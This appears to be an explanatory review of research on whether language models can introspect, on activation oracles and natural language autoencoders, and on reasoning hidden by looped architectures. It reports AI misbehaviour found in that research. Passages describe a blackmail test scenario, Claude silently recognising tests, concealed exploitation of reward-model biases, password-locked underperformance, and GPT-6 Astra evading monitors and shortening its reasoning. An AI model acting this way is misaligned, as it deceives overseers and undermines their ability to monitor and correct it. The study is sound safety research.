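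The correlation was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Both are well above zero, but even the higher one accounts for only about 29% of the variation in the weights (0.54²).

The models could not have inferred Macbeth's preferences from common sense, because the random weights were as likely to make him dislike large flats as like them. The trained models' choices might still have partly reflected ordinary preferences, in which case a guess based on those preferences would be partly right. To check this, the researchers asked the untrained original models the same questions. Their answers correlated at only 0.10 (GPT-4o) and −0.01 (GPT-4o-mini) with the weights the trained models were using.

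The models could not have inferred their preferences by looking back at their choices, as an observer would, because the choices and the reports took place in separate conversations, and the request for a report told the models not to state a choice. They must have relied on something that the training had changed inside them. An outsider with only the same prompt could not have known the weights, so the reports meet a version of the test that Nisbett and Wilson set for people.

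The prompt in *Self-Interpretability* named all five attributes, so the models never had to work out which factors mattered. In the hiring experiments, models explained their decisions without mentioning race or gender. *Self-Interpretability* shows that a model can report roughly how much a factor matters when asked about it, but not that it would mention the factor unasked.

### Practice at reporting

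In a second experiment, the researchers trained each model to report the weights by giving it the correct ones for 50 of the buyers as examples. They tested it on the other 50, then swapped the two halves. The correlation rose to 0.74 for GPT-4o and 0.75 for GPT-4o-mini. Both are close to the average of 0.80 that Morris and colleagues found in one of their studies of people choosing homes.

The examples used the target weights as answers, although the learned weights would have been more accurate. The two probably differed because the models had kept some ordinary preferences. The researchers didn't want the models to improve just by learning to report those preferences.

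The third experiment used 100 new buyers who had not appeared in any training, such as Jean Valjean choosing between breakfast cereals. The models had to rely on their own ideas about what each buyer would like. The researchers estimated the models' native decision weights from 100 choices per buyer. Before the training in reporting, the correlation between the reported and estimated weights was 0.46 for GPT-4o and 0.40 for GPT-4o-mini. After the training, the correlations were 0.71 and 0.70, respectively.

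The result for native weights is the most useful in practice, because people mostly want to know about preferences that nobody planted. It is also the easiest to explain without self-knowledge, because the native weights were not random. A model that chooses cereal by common sense can use the same common sense to describe its choices. Practice in reporting weights may have taught the models to express such guesses better on the scale, rather than to consult their own preferences.

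### Inspecting a decision or recalling a fact

The first two experiments are harder to explain away, but they do not show how the models produced their reports. A model might inspect how it weighs the options. Alternatively, training might have given it both a tendency to choose small flats for Macbeth and the stored fact that Macbeth dislikes large ones. The model could then recall the fact without consulting the tendency. *Self-Interpretability* acknowledges that it did not test which of these happened.

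Two of its researchers, Adam Morris and Dillon Plunkett, discuss the problem in a 2025 essay, *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*. In causal bypassing, an intervention such as training changes both the model's behaviour and its report, but the report doesn't depend on the behaviour. Morris and Plunkett compare this to a person who reads in a popular psychology book that people rely on a certain heuristic, and who can then correctly guess that they use it too, without ever having noticed themselves doing so.

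Suppose a model learns to take risks and also stores the fact that it takes risks. If it later stopped taking them, it would still describe itself as risk-seeking if it relied on the stored fact, but its description would change if it depended on the preference itself. Morris and Plunkett expect reports that depend on the preference to hold up better in unfamiliar situations, since training can't store a fact about every situation in advance.

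They point out that the hint experiments have the same weakness. A model could mention a hint because it is in the prompt, not because the model used it. So when a model acknowledges a professor's opinion, it may only be repeating what it read, even if the opinion influenced its answer.

*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) suggests that ordinary training can easily produce accurate self-reports of the recalled kind. Its researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 500 questions to produce arbitrary words at the start of its replies. They then asked it things like "What will my first word likely be?", which it had never seen in training, and found that it had learned to answer these as well. The model may simply have associated each question with its word, and so produced the word whether it was replying or predicting its reply. (It could answer only with one of 50 words, which made the task easier.)

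### Accurate choices first, accurate reports later

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the first experiment on open-weight models to compare how a model makes a choice with how it reports on that choice. They trained five Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. Before training, the reports of all but the smallest model partly agreed with their choices, probably because both followed common sense. Training made every model's choices accurate but disrupted this agreement, and only the largest model began to recover it. In the models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, the correlation turned negative, which the researchers can't fully explain.

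With better training settings, the largest model eventually reported its weights well, although the researchers never trained it to report. After 1,000 training steps, its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the target weights, but its reports had a correlation of only about 0.25 with its choices. A model can therefore have a preference that strongly affects its choices and still describe it badly. After 3,000 steps, the correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83.

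The training had changed only an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to each layer. The researchers switched the adapter off a few layers at a time and compared the effects after 1,000 and 3,000 training steps. At 3,000 steps, the information about preferences was present five or six layers earlier. The researchers suggest that the model already had mechanisms for putting such information into words, but that these could use it only if it was available in an early enough layer.

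To test this, they trained the 14-billion-parameter model with adapters in only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers. These versions reported their preferences much more accurately than one with adapters in every layer. Adapters in only the later layers gave no such improvement, so the cause was not just the smaller number of trainable weights. This is good evidence that the location of a preference affects whether a model can report it.

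The researchers also looked for parts of the model that contributed to both choosing and reporting. They built 32 pairs of models, each pair trained on the same new buyer. Both models in a pair chose well, but only one reported accurately. For each model, they estimated how much each part of the adapter contributed to its choices and to its reports, then measured how similar the two patterns were. On a scale where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means no relation, the similarity averaged 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the others. In the accurate reporters, the contributions to both tasks peaked at layer 38. In the others, the contributions to reports also peaked there, but the contributions to choices peaked at layer 49.

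These estimates are approximate, so the researchers also ran an intervention. They ranked the parts of an adapter by their importance for one task, switched on only the top few, and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the other task returned. The accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the effect.

This counts against the simplest version of the recall explanation, in which a model stores one thing for choosing and another for describing its choices. Models that report accurately seem to draw partly on the same stored preference for both tasks. But this doesn't require a model to observe itself choosing, since the same preference could produce a choice in one conversation and a description in another.

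The method also can't show whether a particular model's report is trustworthy, because the two groups' scores overlap. Some models that reported accurately scored low, and Atkinson and colleagues suggest they might be right for unrelated reasons. Across different buyers within a single model, the correlation between similarity and accuracy was only about 0.2. They also found less of a delay between improvements in choices and reports in a Gemma model with 31 billion parameters. It could learn to report accurately, but its reports either improved together with its choices or stayed poor.

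### Two conditions for introspection

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, New York University, May 2026) is a broader critique of claims that models can introspect. It sets two conditions. The first, privileged access, rules out reports that anyone could work out from the input.

The second requirement, which Singh and colleagues call second-order computation, is that the model must represent something about its own states and not merely use them. A model's judgement that a film review is positive depends on its activations, as all its outputs do, but nobody would call that judgement introspection. They also describe a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations grow unusually large. The rule could be very reliable without representing the activations as its own.

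They tested the first condition on an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues. Llama-3.1-8B read a series of sentences, such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried", each with a label derived from the model's own activations. It then predicted the labels of new sentences fairly well, which seemed to show that it had access to its activations. But in one version, the labels came from a probe for unethical behaviour, so anyone could have spotted the pattern from the sentences alone.

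Singh and colleagues retrained the probe on shuffled labels, which removed the connection with ethics. The model's accuracy then fell nearly to the level it would reach by always giving the more common label. In another version, the labels came from the direction in which the activations varied most, and a simple classifier given only the input to the first layer did as well as the model or better.

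They found the same problem in an experiment by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, in which models chose one of three answers to predict how strongly they would stick to a known fact, such as the capital of France, when the prompt contradicted it. In one test, Llama-3-70B was right 46% of the time, while a classifier that saw only the names "France" and "Rome" was right 50% of the time.

These controls show that the original results are not evidence of privileged access, which is all that Singh and colleagues conclude. The models could still have such access. A person can tell you that they are hungry but not whether an arbitrary set of their neurons is firing, and a probe trained on shuffled labels may pick out something equally arbitrary.

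For the second condition, they re-examined an experiment by Jack Lindsey at Anthropic, who added a concept to Claude's activations and asked whether it noticed an injected "thought". Claude sometimes did, and seldom reported one when there was none. Morris and Plunkett thought that this experiment avoided causal bypassing, at least for the question of whether an injection had occurred. A vector for capital letters, for example, has no obvious connection with the idea of being tampered with. (A later note in their essay accepts that the problem may remain.)

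Singh and colleagues suspected that models were only noticing something unusual. They added trials that left the activations unchanged but included a line such as "You are obsessed with X" in the prompt. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's result, often classed these prompts as injections. When the researchers added an option for manipulated prompts, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Singh and colleagues could not run the test on Lindsey's Claude model.

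A model may need little self-knowledge to report correctly where an injection occurred. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) found that a simple probe could locate injections more often than chance even in untrained networks with random weights.

Singh and colleagues call *Self-Interpretability* "the most carefully controlled positive result in this literature", though they did not rerun it. They accept that the random weights and separate conversations meet the first condition, as long as the outsider sees only one conversation. They consider it unresolved whether the second condition is met, because the models may have retrieved a stored fact.

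An outsider who can ask a model to make choices can learn much more about it than one who sees a single conversation, and researchers disagree about whether a test of introspection should compare the model with such an outsider. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, use a fairly lenient standard. They don't accept a model's description of its creative process as introspection, but they do accept, as a minimal example, a model's correct inference of its temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the software picks each token. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) replies that a third party could have judged the temperature just as well by prompting the model. It requires a self-report to be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same or less computation.

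By that standard, even accurate reports of weights probably fail. Atkinson and colleagues needed only 16 choices per buyer, along with the probability the model gave each option, to estimate weights that correlated at 0.92 with the targets. To get a correlation of 0.83 between reports and choices, they averaged 24 reports, each taking many more tokens than a choice. An outsider who already knows the five attributes would do better to ask for choices.

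Neither this standard nor the second-order condition settles whether a report is useful. An auditor who wants to know how a model weighs the size of a flat needs an accurate report and some reason to think it will stay accurate. It matters less whether the model represents its states as its own. The comparison of resources does matter to an auditor, but it would favour self-reports when choices are slow, expensive or dangerous to collect.

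### When other models are a better guide

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) examines cases in which someone might want to ask a model how it would behave instead of testing it. It reports nine tests of behaviour, including tests for discrimination, lying under pressure and reward hacking. These were run on six small or medium-sized models, and on three leading models with and without reasoning. Unlike the buyers' preferences, the tendencies tested had not been trained into the models for the experiment.

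One test measured how often a model gives up a correct answer when a user objects, for each subject in MMLU. The researchers asked the model to predict these rates and correlated its predictions with its real behaviour. Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would never give in on any subject. The other models' average behaviour predicted Llama's real behaviour better, with a correlation of 0.37.

Over all nine tests, the average correlations were as follows:

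| Basis for predicting a model's behaviour | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Its report about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its prediction about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its prediction about capable AI agents in general, from the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, from the same questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

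The exact questions improved predictions, but asking the model about itself did not. Models' predictions correlated with their own behaviour at 0.27 and with other models' behaviour at 0.25, a much smaller gap than privileged access should have produced. A model shown a record of its past behaviour predicted the rest of its behaviour less accurately (0.19) than another model did from the same record (0.28). Larger and newer models were better at predicting how AI assistants behave, but the researchers found no clear improvement in the models' knowledge of themselves.

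Models gave more flattering answers when asked about themselves. Where a high rate was harmful, they predicted a rate for themselves 0.15 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, than for AI agents in general.

Other models' behaviour is a strong baseline only where models behave alike. In the test of which subjects are hard for a model, only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to the individual model, so it had almost nothing distinctive to report about itself. In two tests of whether AI agents follow a company's policies, the share was about 97%, but the models' direct reports still had correlations of just 0.01 and 0.08. These cases were also the hardest to predict, because the interactions were long and the models were shown at most the beginning.

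Models reported different things in the two studies, which may explain why these results seem to contradict *Self-Interpretability*. A weight for ceiling height affects every choice between flats, so that information can be available to a model in a single forward pass. The rate at which a model gives in to users describes many separate conversations, and Blandfort and Pawar suggest that no single pass represents it. Preferring small flats also doesn't reflect badly on a model, as giving in to users might. The results still cast further doubt on the third experiment with the buyers, which did not check whether another model's reports would have predicted the native weights equally well.

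Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models, each on records of its own behaviour. The models got better at predicting the behaviour in the records, but the training changed how they behaved, so their predictions partly described the models as they were before training. The improvement didn't carry over broadly to other kinds of behaviour.

### Training a model to explain itself or another model

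Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, kept the model under study fixed so that training would not change the computations being explained. They trained a copy of it to explain the original, and trained other models on the same explanations. If models have privileged access to their own computations that training can draw on, the copy should explain the original best.

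In one task, an explainer model received a feature from Llama-3.1-8B's activations and had to describe the text that activates it. Another model compared the descriptions with reference labels and scored them out of 100. The copy of Llama-3.1-8B scored 76 and Qwen3-8B scored 70. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 64, or 74 after the researchers trained a way to convert the smaller model's activations into the larger model's. Llama-3-8B, an earlier relative of Llama-3.1-8B, scored 77.

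The last result suggests that an explainer benefits from having activations similar to those of the model it explains, not from being the same model. Singh and colleagues raise a related objection that the copy's advantage is a consequence of how models are built, not evidence of introspection, because a model can already process its own activations, whereas another model has to learn to translate them. The advantage could still be useful. With less than 1% of the training features, the copy reached 71% of its final score, while Qwen3-8B reached 35% of its own.

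A second task used the kind of hint that models often fail to acknowledge. Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU that ended with a line such as "Hint: A". The explainers had to predict whether its answer would change without the hint, and what the new answer would be. The trained copy of Qwen3-8B got both parts right in 83% of cases, compared with 58% for a trained Llama-3.1-8B. Without training, Qwen3-8B got both right in 9%. It predicted a change in only 8.6% of cases, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that the hint changed about half the answers.

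This is better evidence of privileged access, because both explainers received only text and neither had to translate activations. The copy may have worked out how it would answer without the hint and compared the two answers, as in the explanation of Binder and colleagues' results. An auditor could learn from that comparison that the hint influenced the answer, but not how. However, the question already named the factor, as it did with the five attributes of a flat.

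*Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence that training a model to explain decisions can do more than teach it to imitate good explanations unconnected to its own behaviour. Models that learned to explain the predictions of a similar model often described their own current behaviour more accurately than the behaviour in their training examples, whereas pure imitation would have fitted the examples better. The effect depended on how well the examples matched the model. With Qwen3-8B and questions that contained hints, it appeared when at least 70% of the training explanations agreed with the model's current behaviour, and the accuracy of the explanations fell sharply at 60% or below.

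*Self-Interpretability* suggests that similar training might make chains of thought more faithful. Developers are wary of rewarding a model directly for what it writes in its reasoning because this could teach it to hide things. Training it to answer separate questions about its preferences might avoid that risk, but the researchers did not test this.

*Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes a way to train self-reports without changing each model separately. The researchers planted a known behaviour in each of many copies of a model. Some copies, for example, answered maths questions correctly only if the prompt contained a password. They then trained a single add-on to make these copies describe their behaviours, and tested it on copies not used in that training. This goes further than asking about five named attributes, because the model has to say what the behaviour is. But the researchers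 can check the model's answers only for behaviours they planted, so they can't be sure it would also report one that arose in ordinary training.

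## Translating a model's internal activity into words

Even a model trained to describe its own behaviour may leave out a heuristic it uses. Researchers can avoid relying on its reports by copying its activations and training a second model to put them into words. But the second model is also a language model and can write a plausible but false account, so its descriptions need outside checks, just as self-reports do.

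### Asking questions about activations

An activation oracle is a copy of a model that researchers have trained to answer questions about activations. Suppose they want to know whether a model that has just read a film review represents the review as positive. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, do this in four steps:

1. They run the model on the review and save its activations at one layer, for one or more tokens.
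2. They write a prompt for the oracle that contains the layer's number, a placeholder for each saved activation, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?"
3. They run the oracle on this prompt. In one of its first layers, they add each saved activation to the oracle's own activation at the matching placeholder.
4. The oracle answers in ordinary text.

If **h** is the oracle's own activation and **v** is the saved one, the new activation is

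**h** + |**h**| **v** / |**v**|,

where the bars mean the length of a list of numbers treated as an arrow. If **h** has a length of 10 and **v** has a length of 50, the researchers divide **v** by 5 before adding it, so that it doesn't swamp the oracle's own activation.

The oracle learns from about a million examples with answers the researchers know. Some are questions about instructions a model had received, such as to talk like a pirate. Others are yes-or-no questions about a text, or tasks in which the oracle predicts the words just before or after the saved activations.

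Karvonen and colleagues then tested oracles on information that did not appear in the text. They used 20 copies of Gemma-2-9B, each trained to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without writing it. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, although it had not been trained on activations from these copies. The best earlier method that used activations identified it 4% of the time. In another test, a Llama model followed a coded instruction that it would not reveal, and the oracle identified the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method.

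Reading activations was not always the best approach. In one of the three tests of secrets, researchers did better without activations, by having the model continue a text that began with words like "The secret is". In another experiment, models learned facts about 100 fictional people, such as their favourite food. When the oracles for open-weight models received activations from a prompt that gave only a person's name, they answered about 14% of questions correctly, while the models answered over 80% when asked directly. The activations for a name may not have contained all those facts. Still, when a model has no reason to hide the answer, asking it is much easier than reading its activations.

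### From an activation to a description and back

An oracle's user has to think of the right question, and the question may suggest an answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) describes a tool developed at Anthropic that needs neither a question nor training examples with known answers.

A natural language autoencoder uses two further copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives one activation and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. The researchers compare the rebuilt activation with the original and train both copies to bring them closer together. They measure success by

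score = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations) / (average squared error of always guessing the average activation).

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the rebuilt activations have an error of 0.15, the score is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. A perfect reconstruction would score 1.

Without preparation, the verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never received an activation from a later layer in place of a word. The researchers therefore first train both copies on summaries of texts that another Claude model has written, which brings the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. They then give the verbalizer a higher reward when its description leads to a better reconstruction. The finished autoencoders score between 0.6 and 0.8.

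The verbalizer is like a witness describing a face, and the reconstructor is like an artist who has never seen the face and draws it from the description. If the drawing is a good likeness, the description must have contained information about the face. Likewise, if the reconstructor does much better than guessing the average activation, the verbalizer's text must have contained information about the activation.

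An accurate reconstruction of a model's internal activity doesn't show that every statement in the description was true. In one example from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the text was about Korean historical records, and the description named a chronicle that the text did not mention. When they deleted individual statements from descriptions, losing a true one generally harmed the reconstruction most, but losing a false one on a related subject did more harm than losing a false one on an unrelated subject. Training can therefore reward a false detail if it indicates the right topic.

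The two copies could also develop a private code, in which the words carry information that a human reader would miss. To check, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the text. More fundamentally, a score of 0.7 leaves 30% of the variation unexplained, and the missing part might include whatever decided a particular answer. As with probes, only an intervention can show whether the model used the information in a description.

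### Changing a rabbit into a mouse

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried an intervention on a rhyme in Claude Opus 4.6. They gave the model the first line of a couplet, in which a man sees a carrot and has to "grab it", and its second line compared his hunger to a starving rabbit's. Lindsey and colleagues earlier used attribution graphs to show that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents "rabbit" as a candidate rhyme before it starts the second line of this couplet. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted to know whether a description of the activations would show the same plan in Opus 4.6.

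The researchers took the activation at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. The verbalizer's description repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. It also contained invented details, including a line about someone in a white jacket.

They then edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned the original and the edited description into two activations, and the researchers subtracted the first from the second. Anything the two descriptions had in common, including the white jacket, should largely cancel out, leaving a direction that corresponds to the edit. If **d** is this direction and **h** is Claude's real activation at the line break, the altered activation is

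**h** + *α*|**h**| **d** / |**d**|,

where *α* sets the strength of the change. At a strength of 0.5 or more, Claude stopped writing "rabbit". Its most common rhymes became "mouse" and "house", in roughly equal numbers. The result was often untidy, with endings such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat", and the researchers put the success rate at roughly half.

The experiment shows that the direction affects the rhyme, but there is a simpler explanation than a change of plan. The edited description was full of the word "mouse", so the altered activation might just have made Claude more likely to write that word.

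In a second experiment, the researchers told Claude, in the instructions that precede a conversation, that even numbers would earn a reward. A user then asked for a random odd number. Claude almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward, whereas without the instructions it always gave an odd one. The descriptions of its activations did mention the reward for even numbers. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and applied the difference to the activations as before, Claude gave odd numbers much more often. A random change to the activations had less effect. This edit contained no number for Claude to copy, so the result is better evidence that the description had captured something that influenced the choice. However, the tendency to give even numbers changed with small details of the prompt and didn't seem to occur in the public version of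 the model.

### What Claude had not written

The autoencoder's main practical use so far has been to look for suspicions that Claude does not put into words. Anthropic tests its models in invented scenarios, including one in which Claude could blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in real use. In some cases where Claude did not blackmail the engineer and wrote nothing about being tested, the description of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

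To measure how often Claude recognized a test, the researchers took 50 random tokens from each of its responses and had another model check the descriptions for signs of this recognition. A response counted if at least one description contained such a sign. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives the main results. According to the descriptions, Claude recognized a test in 16% of cases where it had a chance to do damage while writing code, although it never mentioned a test in its own text. The figure was 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and less than 1% for ordinary conversations with users.

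Nobody can look up what Claude really suspected, so the researchers changed things that ought to affect it:

- They compared tests with real use. The measure exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 tests, and on seven of those 10 Claude had written nothing about a test.
- They pushed Claude's activations towards or away from a direction that they had found by telling it that it was in a test. The measure rose and fell accordingly.
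- They had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 tests to look more realistic. The measure stayed the same or fell on all 11, though several of the falls were small enough to be chance.

These checks are fairly convincing evidence that the descriptions respond to something connected with recognizing a test. The percentages are much less informative. If one description in 100 wrongly mentioned a test, and the errors fell at random, then 39% of responses would count (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). The low figure for ordinary conversations suggests that such errors are much rarer. The measure can also miss real cases. On the blackmail test, it found less awareness than Claude had openly expressed, and it found no sign of suspicion even at tokens next to a written one. A model can also recognize a test without suspecting a trap. Some of the SWE-bench descriptions just noted that the task had that benchmark's format,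 which a model could know from its training text.

Other findings were easier to confirm. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. In one such conversation the user mentioned vodka, but descriptions of the model's activity before that word already referred to Russian, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The researchers therefore suspected a fault in the training data, and later found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language.

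In another case, Claude had to use a calculation tool for a sum whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, so a reader would have assumed the tool had produced it. The descriptions suggested Claude had worked out 491 before it called the tool. An attribution graph supported this. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while Claude was still reading the problem, and they influenced the answer more than the tool's result did. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where Claude gave its answer. The researchers therefore think Claude registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone.

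They also tried the autoencoder on a model whose hidden motive they already knew. They had trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, which are the models that score answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal that it was doing so. An automated auditor then had to find out why the model behaved oddly. It succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts when it had the autoencoder but no access to the training data, and in less than 3% with other tools.

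### False details, wrong layers and blind spots

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers of these descriptions to trust themes more than details. In their tests, statements about the general subject of a text were true more often than names or supposed quotations, and statements that recurred at neighbouring tokens were true more often than those that appeared once. However, they could only test statements about the text Claude was reading, since those can be checked against the text itself. The error rate is unknown for statements about Claude's reasoning, which are the ones an auditor wants.

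The results also depend on which layer the researchers read. In the audit, descriptions of activations from just before the middle of the model referred to the biases of reward models. Descriptions from two-thirds of the way through often mentioned individual habits but not the motive behind them. Oracles' results also vary by layer. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared layers in Qwen3.6-27B on the secret-word task. Accuracy was 6% halfway through the model and 41% three-quarters of the way through. For Gemma-2-9B, the best of the three depths tested was a quarter of the way through. The researchers could choose the best layer because they knew the secret words, but an auditor who doesn't know what a model is hiding can't choose it that way.

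Oracles would be more useful if they could indicate when they were guessing. A well-calibrated oracle would be right 80% of the time when it reported 80% confidence. Torrielli and colleagues asked four oracles for a confidence from 0 to 100 and got no useful information from any of them. The oracle for Gemma-2-9B answered "100" almost every time, though it was right only 22% of the time. The one for Qwen3.6-27B was more confident on average when it was wrong than when it was right.

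Two other methods worked better. The researchers asked the same question 20 times and counted how often the most common answer came up. For one model whose secret word was "blue", the oracle claimed 100% confidence in both a right and a wrong answer, but repeated questioning gave the right one 75% and the wrong one 10%. They also supplied a list of the 20 possible words and calculated which of them the oracle considered most probable:

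| Oracle for | Correct when writing freely | Correct when choosing from the list |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% |

A random guess from the list would be right 5% of the time. The oracles often had the information but wrote something vague, such as "secret" or "password". With a list, an auditor could test specific suspicions about a model, for instance that it prefers the first of two hotels, but a list wouldn't help find a heuristic nobody has thought of.

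An oracle can also learn to overlook something. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained versions of Qwen3-8B to each hide one of five words. An oracle trained on activations from the model that hid "leaf" became worse at detecting "leaf", though they had expected it to become especially good at this. For the models that gave hints most readily, an oracle trained on the original Qwen3-8B named the hidden word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a model that hid a different word and 35% for those trained on a model that hid the same word.

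A probe could still find the hidden word in the oracle's own activations, so the oracle had received the word but failed to report it. When Bersia and Gaintseva removed the effects of the oracle's training from a few middle layers, the word became more probable again. They also trained a model to hide both "leaf" and "moon". The "leaf" oracles tended to miss "leaf" and detect "moon", while the "moon" oracles did the reverse. The "leaf" oracles probably learned to ignore "leaf" because it was present in the activations throughout their training but was hardly ever the answer to a question.

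The effect was smaller for models that refused to discuss their secret, and the experiment covered only five words and one base model. The result still raises a problem for auditors, who may have no clean version of a suspect model to train an oracle on. Anthropic's audit gives some reason for optimism, because its autoencoder started as a copy of the suspect model and still exposed the motive in some attempts.

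### The missing test on arithmetic

None of these papers tests either tool on the arithmetic rules that researchers have found inside language models. The oracle's task was to recover secret words, which are facts rather than rules for reaching an answer. The hidden motive in Anthropic's audit did produce many planted rules, but the autoencoder mainly helped the auditor explain them and did not significantly increase the number the auditor found.

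Three of the autoencoder's results come closer. The rhyme and the sum of 491 each matched a mechanism that attribution graphs had shown, but these mechanisms were a plan and a stored result. In the third, a reward for even numbers changed Claude's answer without appearing in its reply, much like the hints in earlier experiments. The description did reveal the reward, but the researchers had written it into the prompt, so a description that merely repeated the prompt would have mentioned it too. Only the edit from "reward" to "penalty" connected the description with Claude's choice.

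Testing these descriptions on arithmetic seems feasible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an autoencoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model that added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate with a lookup for the last digit. If descriptions of Haiku's activations mentioned a number near 92 and a final 5, they would include something that Haiku's own explanation left out. If they mentioned carrying the one, that might only reflect the schoolbook method in the verbalizer's training text, since it learned from the same kind of text as Haiku.

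Even a good result would leave part of the heuristic unexplained. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a description covers what one activation contains, but not how the model combines information across layers. A description could include "near 92" and "ends in 5", but researchers would still need to trace or alter the computation to learn that the model combines them to get 95.

### Models that reason without text

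Descriptions of activations become more important if models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. An ordinary model can take only a limited number of steps in one forward pass, so it writes out long reasoning where people monitoring the model can read it. Hashim (2026) calls this space a "scratchpad" in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*

Recurrent depth raises the limit on how much sequential computation a model can do per token. A model with this design, also called a looped transformer, sends its activations through the same group of layers several times. If a model has 80 layers and runs 20 of them four times, each token gets 60 + 4 × 20 = 140 layer-steps with no added parameters. A calculation that used to require a written intermediate result might now finish before the model produces the next token.

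In early September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved OpenAI's forthcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, but would make it reveal less of its thinking. Fortune (2026) identified the technique as recurrent depth and reported that OpenAI had used it in part of the model. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), which reprints a TechCrunch article, described the use as limited. Buck Shlegeris, head of the safety organization Redwood Research, did not know whether Astra was much harder to monitor than earlier models. He worried more that OpenAI could later increase the number of recurrent loops until the written reasoning revealed nothing.

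OpenAI's documents confirm that Astra is harder to monitor, but not that recurrent depth is the cause, as reported. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, acknowledges that Astra's reasoning is less useful for monitoring than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When researchers instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected. OpenAI found no sign that it hid messages in innocent-looking text. Neither the overview nor the short section on training in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions recurrent depth. Gizmodo also quotes the card's finding that, in one evaluation, just telling Astra about a monitor could make it write disproportionately short reasoning.

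Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded to the reports on 2 September (Chinese translation in 凤凰网, *OpenAI首席科学家回应"AI推理不透明"争议*, 2026). He said the computation in OpenAI's most advanced models, including Astra, is less than twice as deep as in GPT-4, and he attributed the decline in monitoring to causes unrelated to architecture. His essay *An Alien Mind* (2026), published four days later, gives three such causes. Models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that OpenAI has to supervise, they have become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do much more without written reasoning.

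Astra could still use loops, since a looped model could easily have less than twice the depth of GPT-4. If Pachocki was counting the steps for one token, the figure does rule out very long hidden calculations between one word and the next. It may not rule them out over a whole answer, because in some looped designs the early steps for one token can use results from the late steps for the previous token. Unwritten reasoning could then grow longer with every token, regardless of the written text. OpenAI has not published enough about Astra's design to settle these questions, and in a later article on looped transformers the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka still referred to "architecture rumors".

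The third cause in Pachocki's essay applies to models with or without loops. Pachocki hopes to supplement reading chains of thought with monitors that have direct access to a model's activations. Loops would make activations harder to interpret with the tools described above. The same layer would run several times for each token, so researchers would have to choose which run to read as well as which layer, and a useful intermediate result might be present in only one run.
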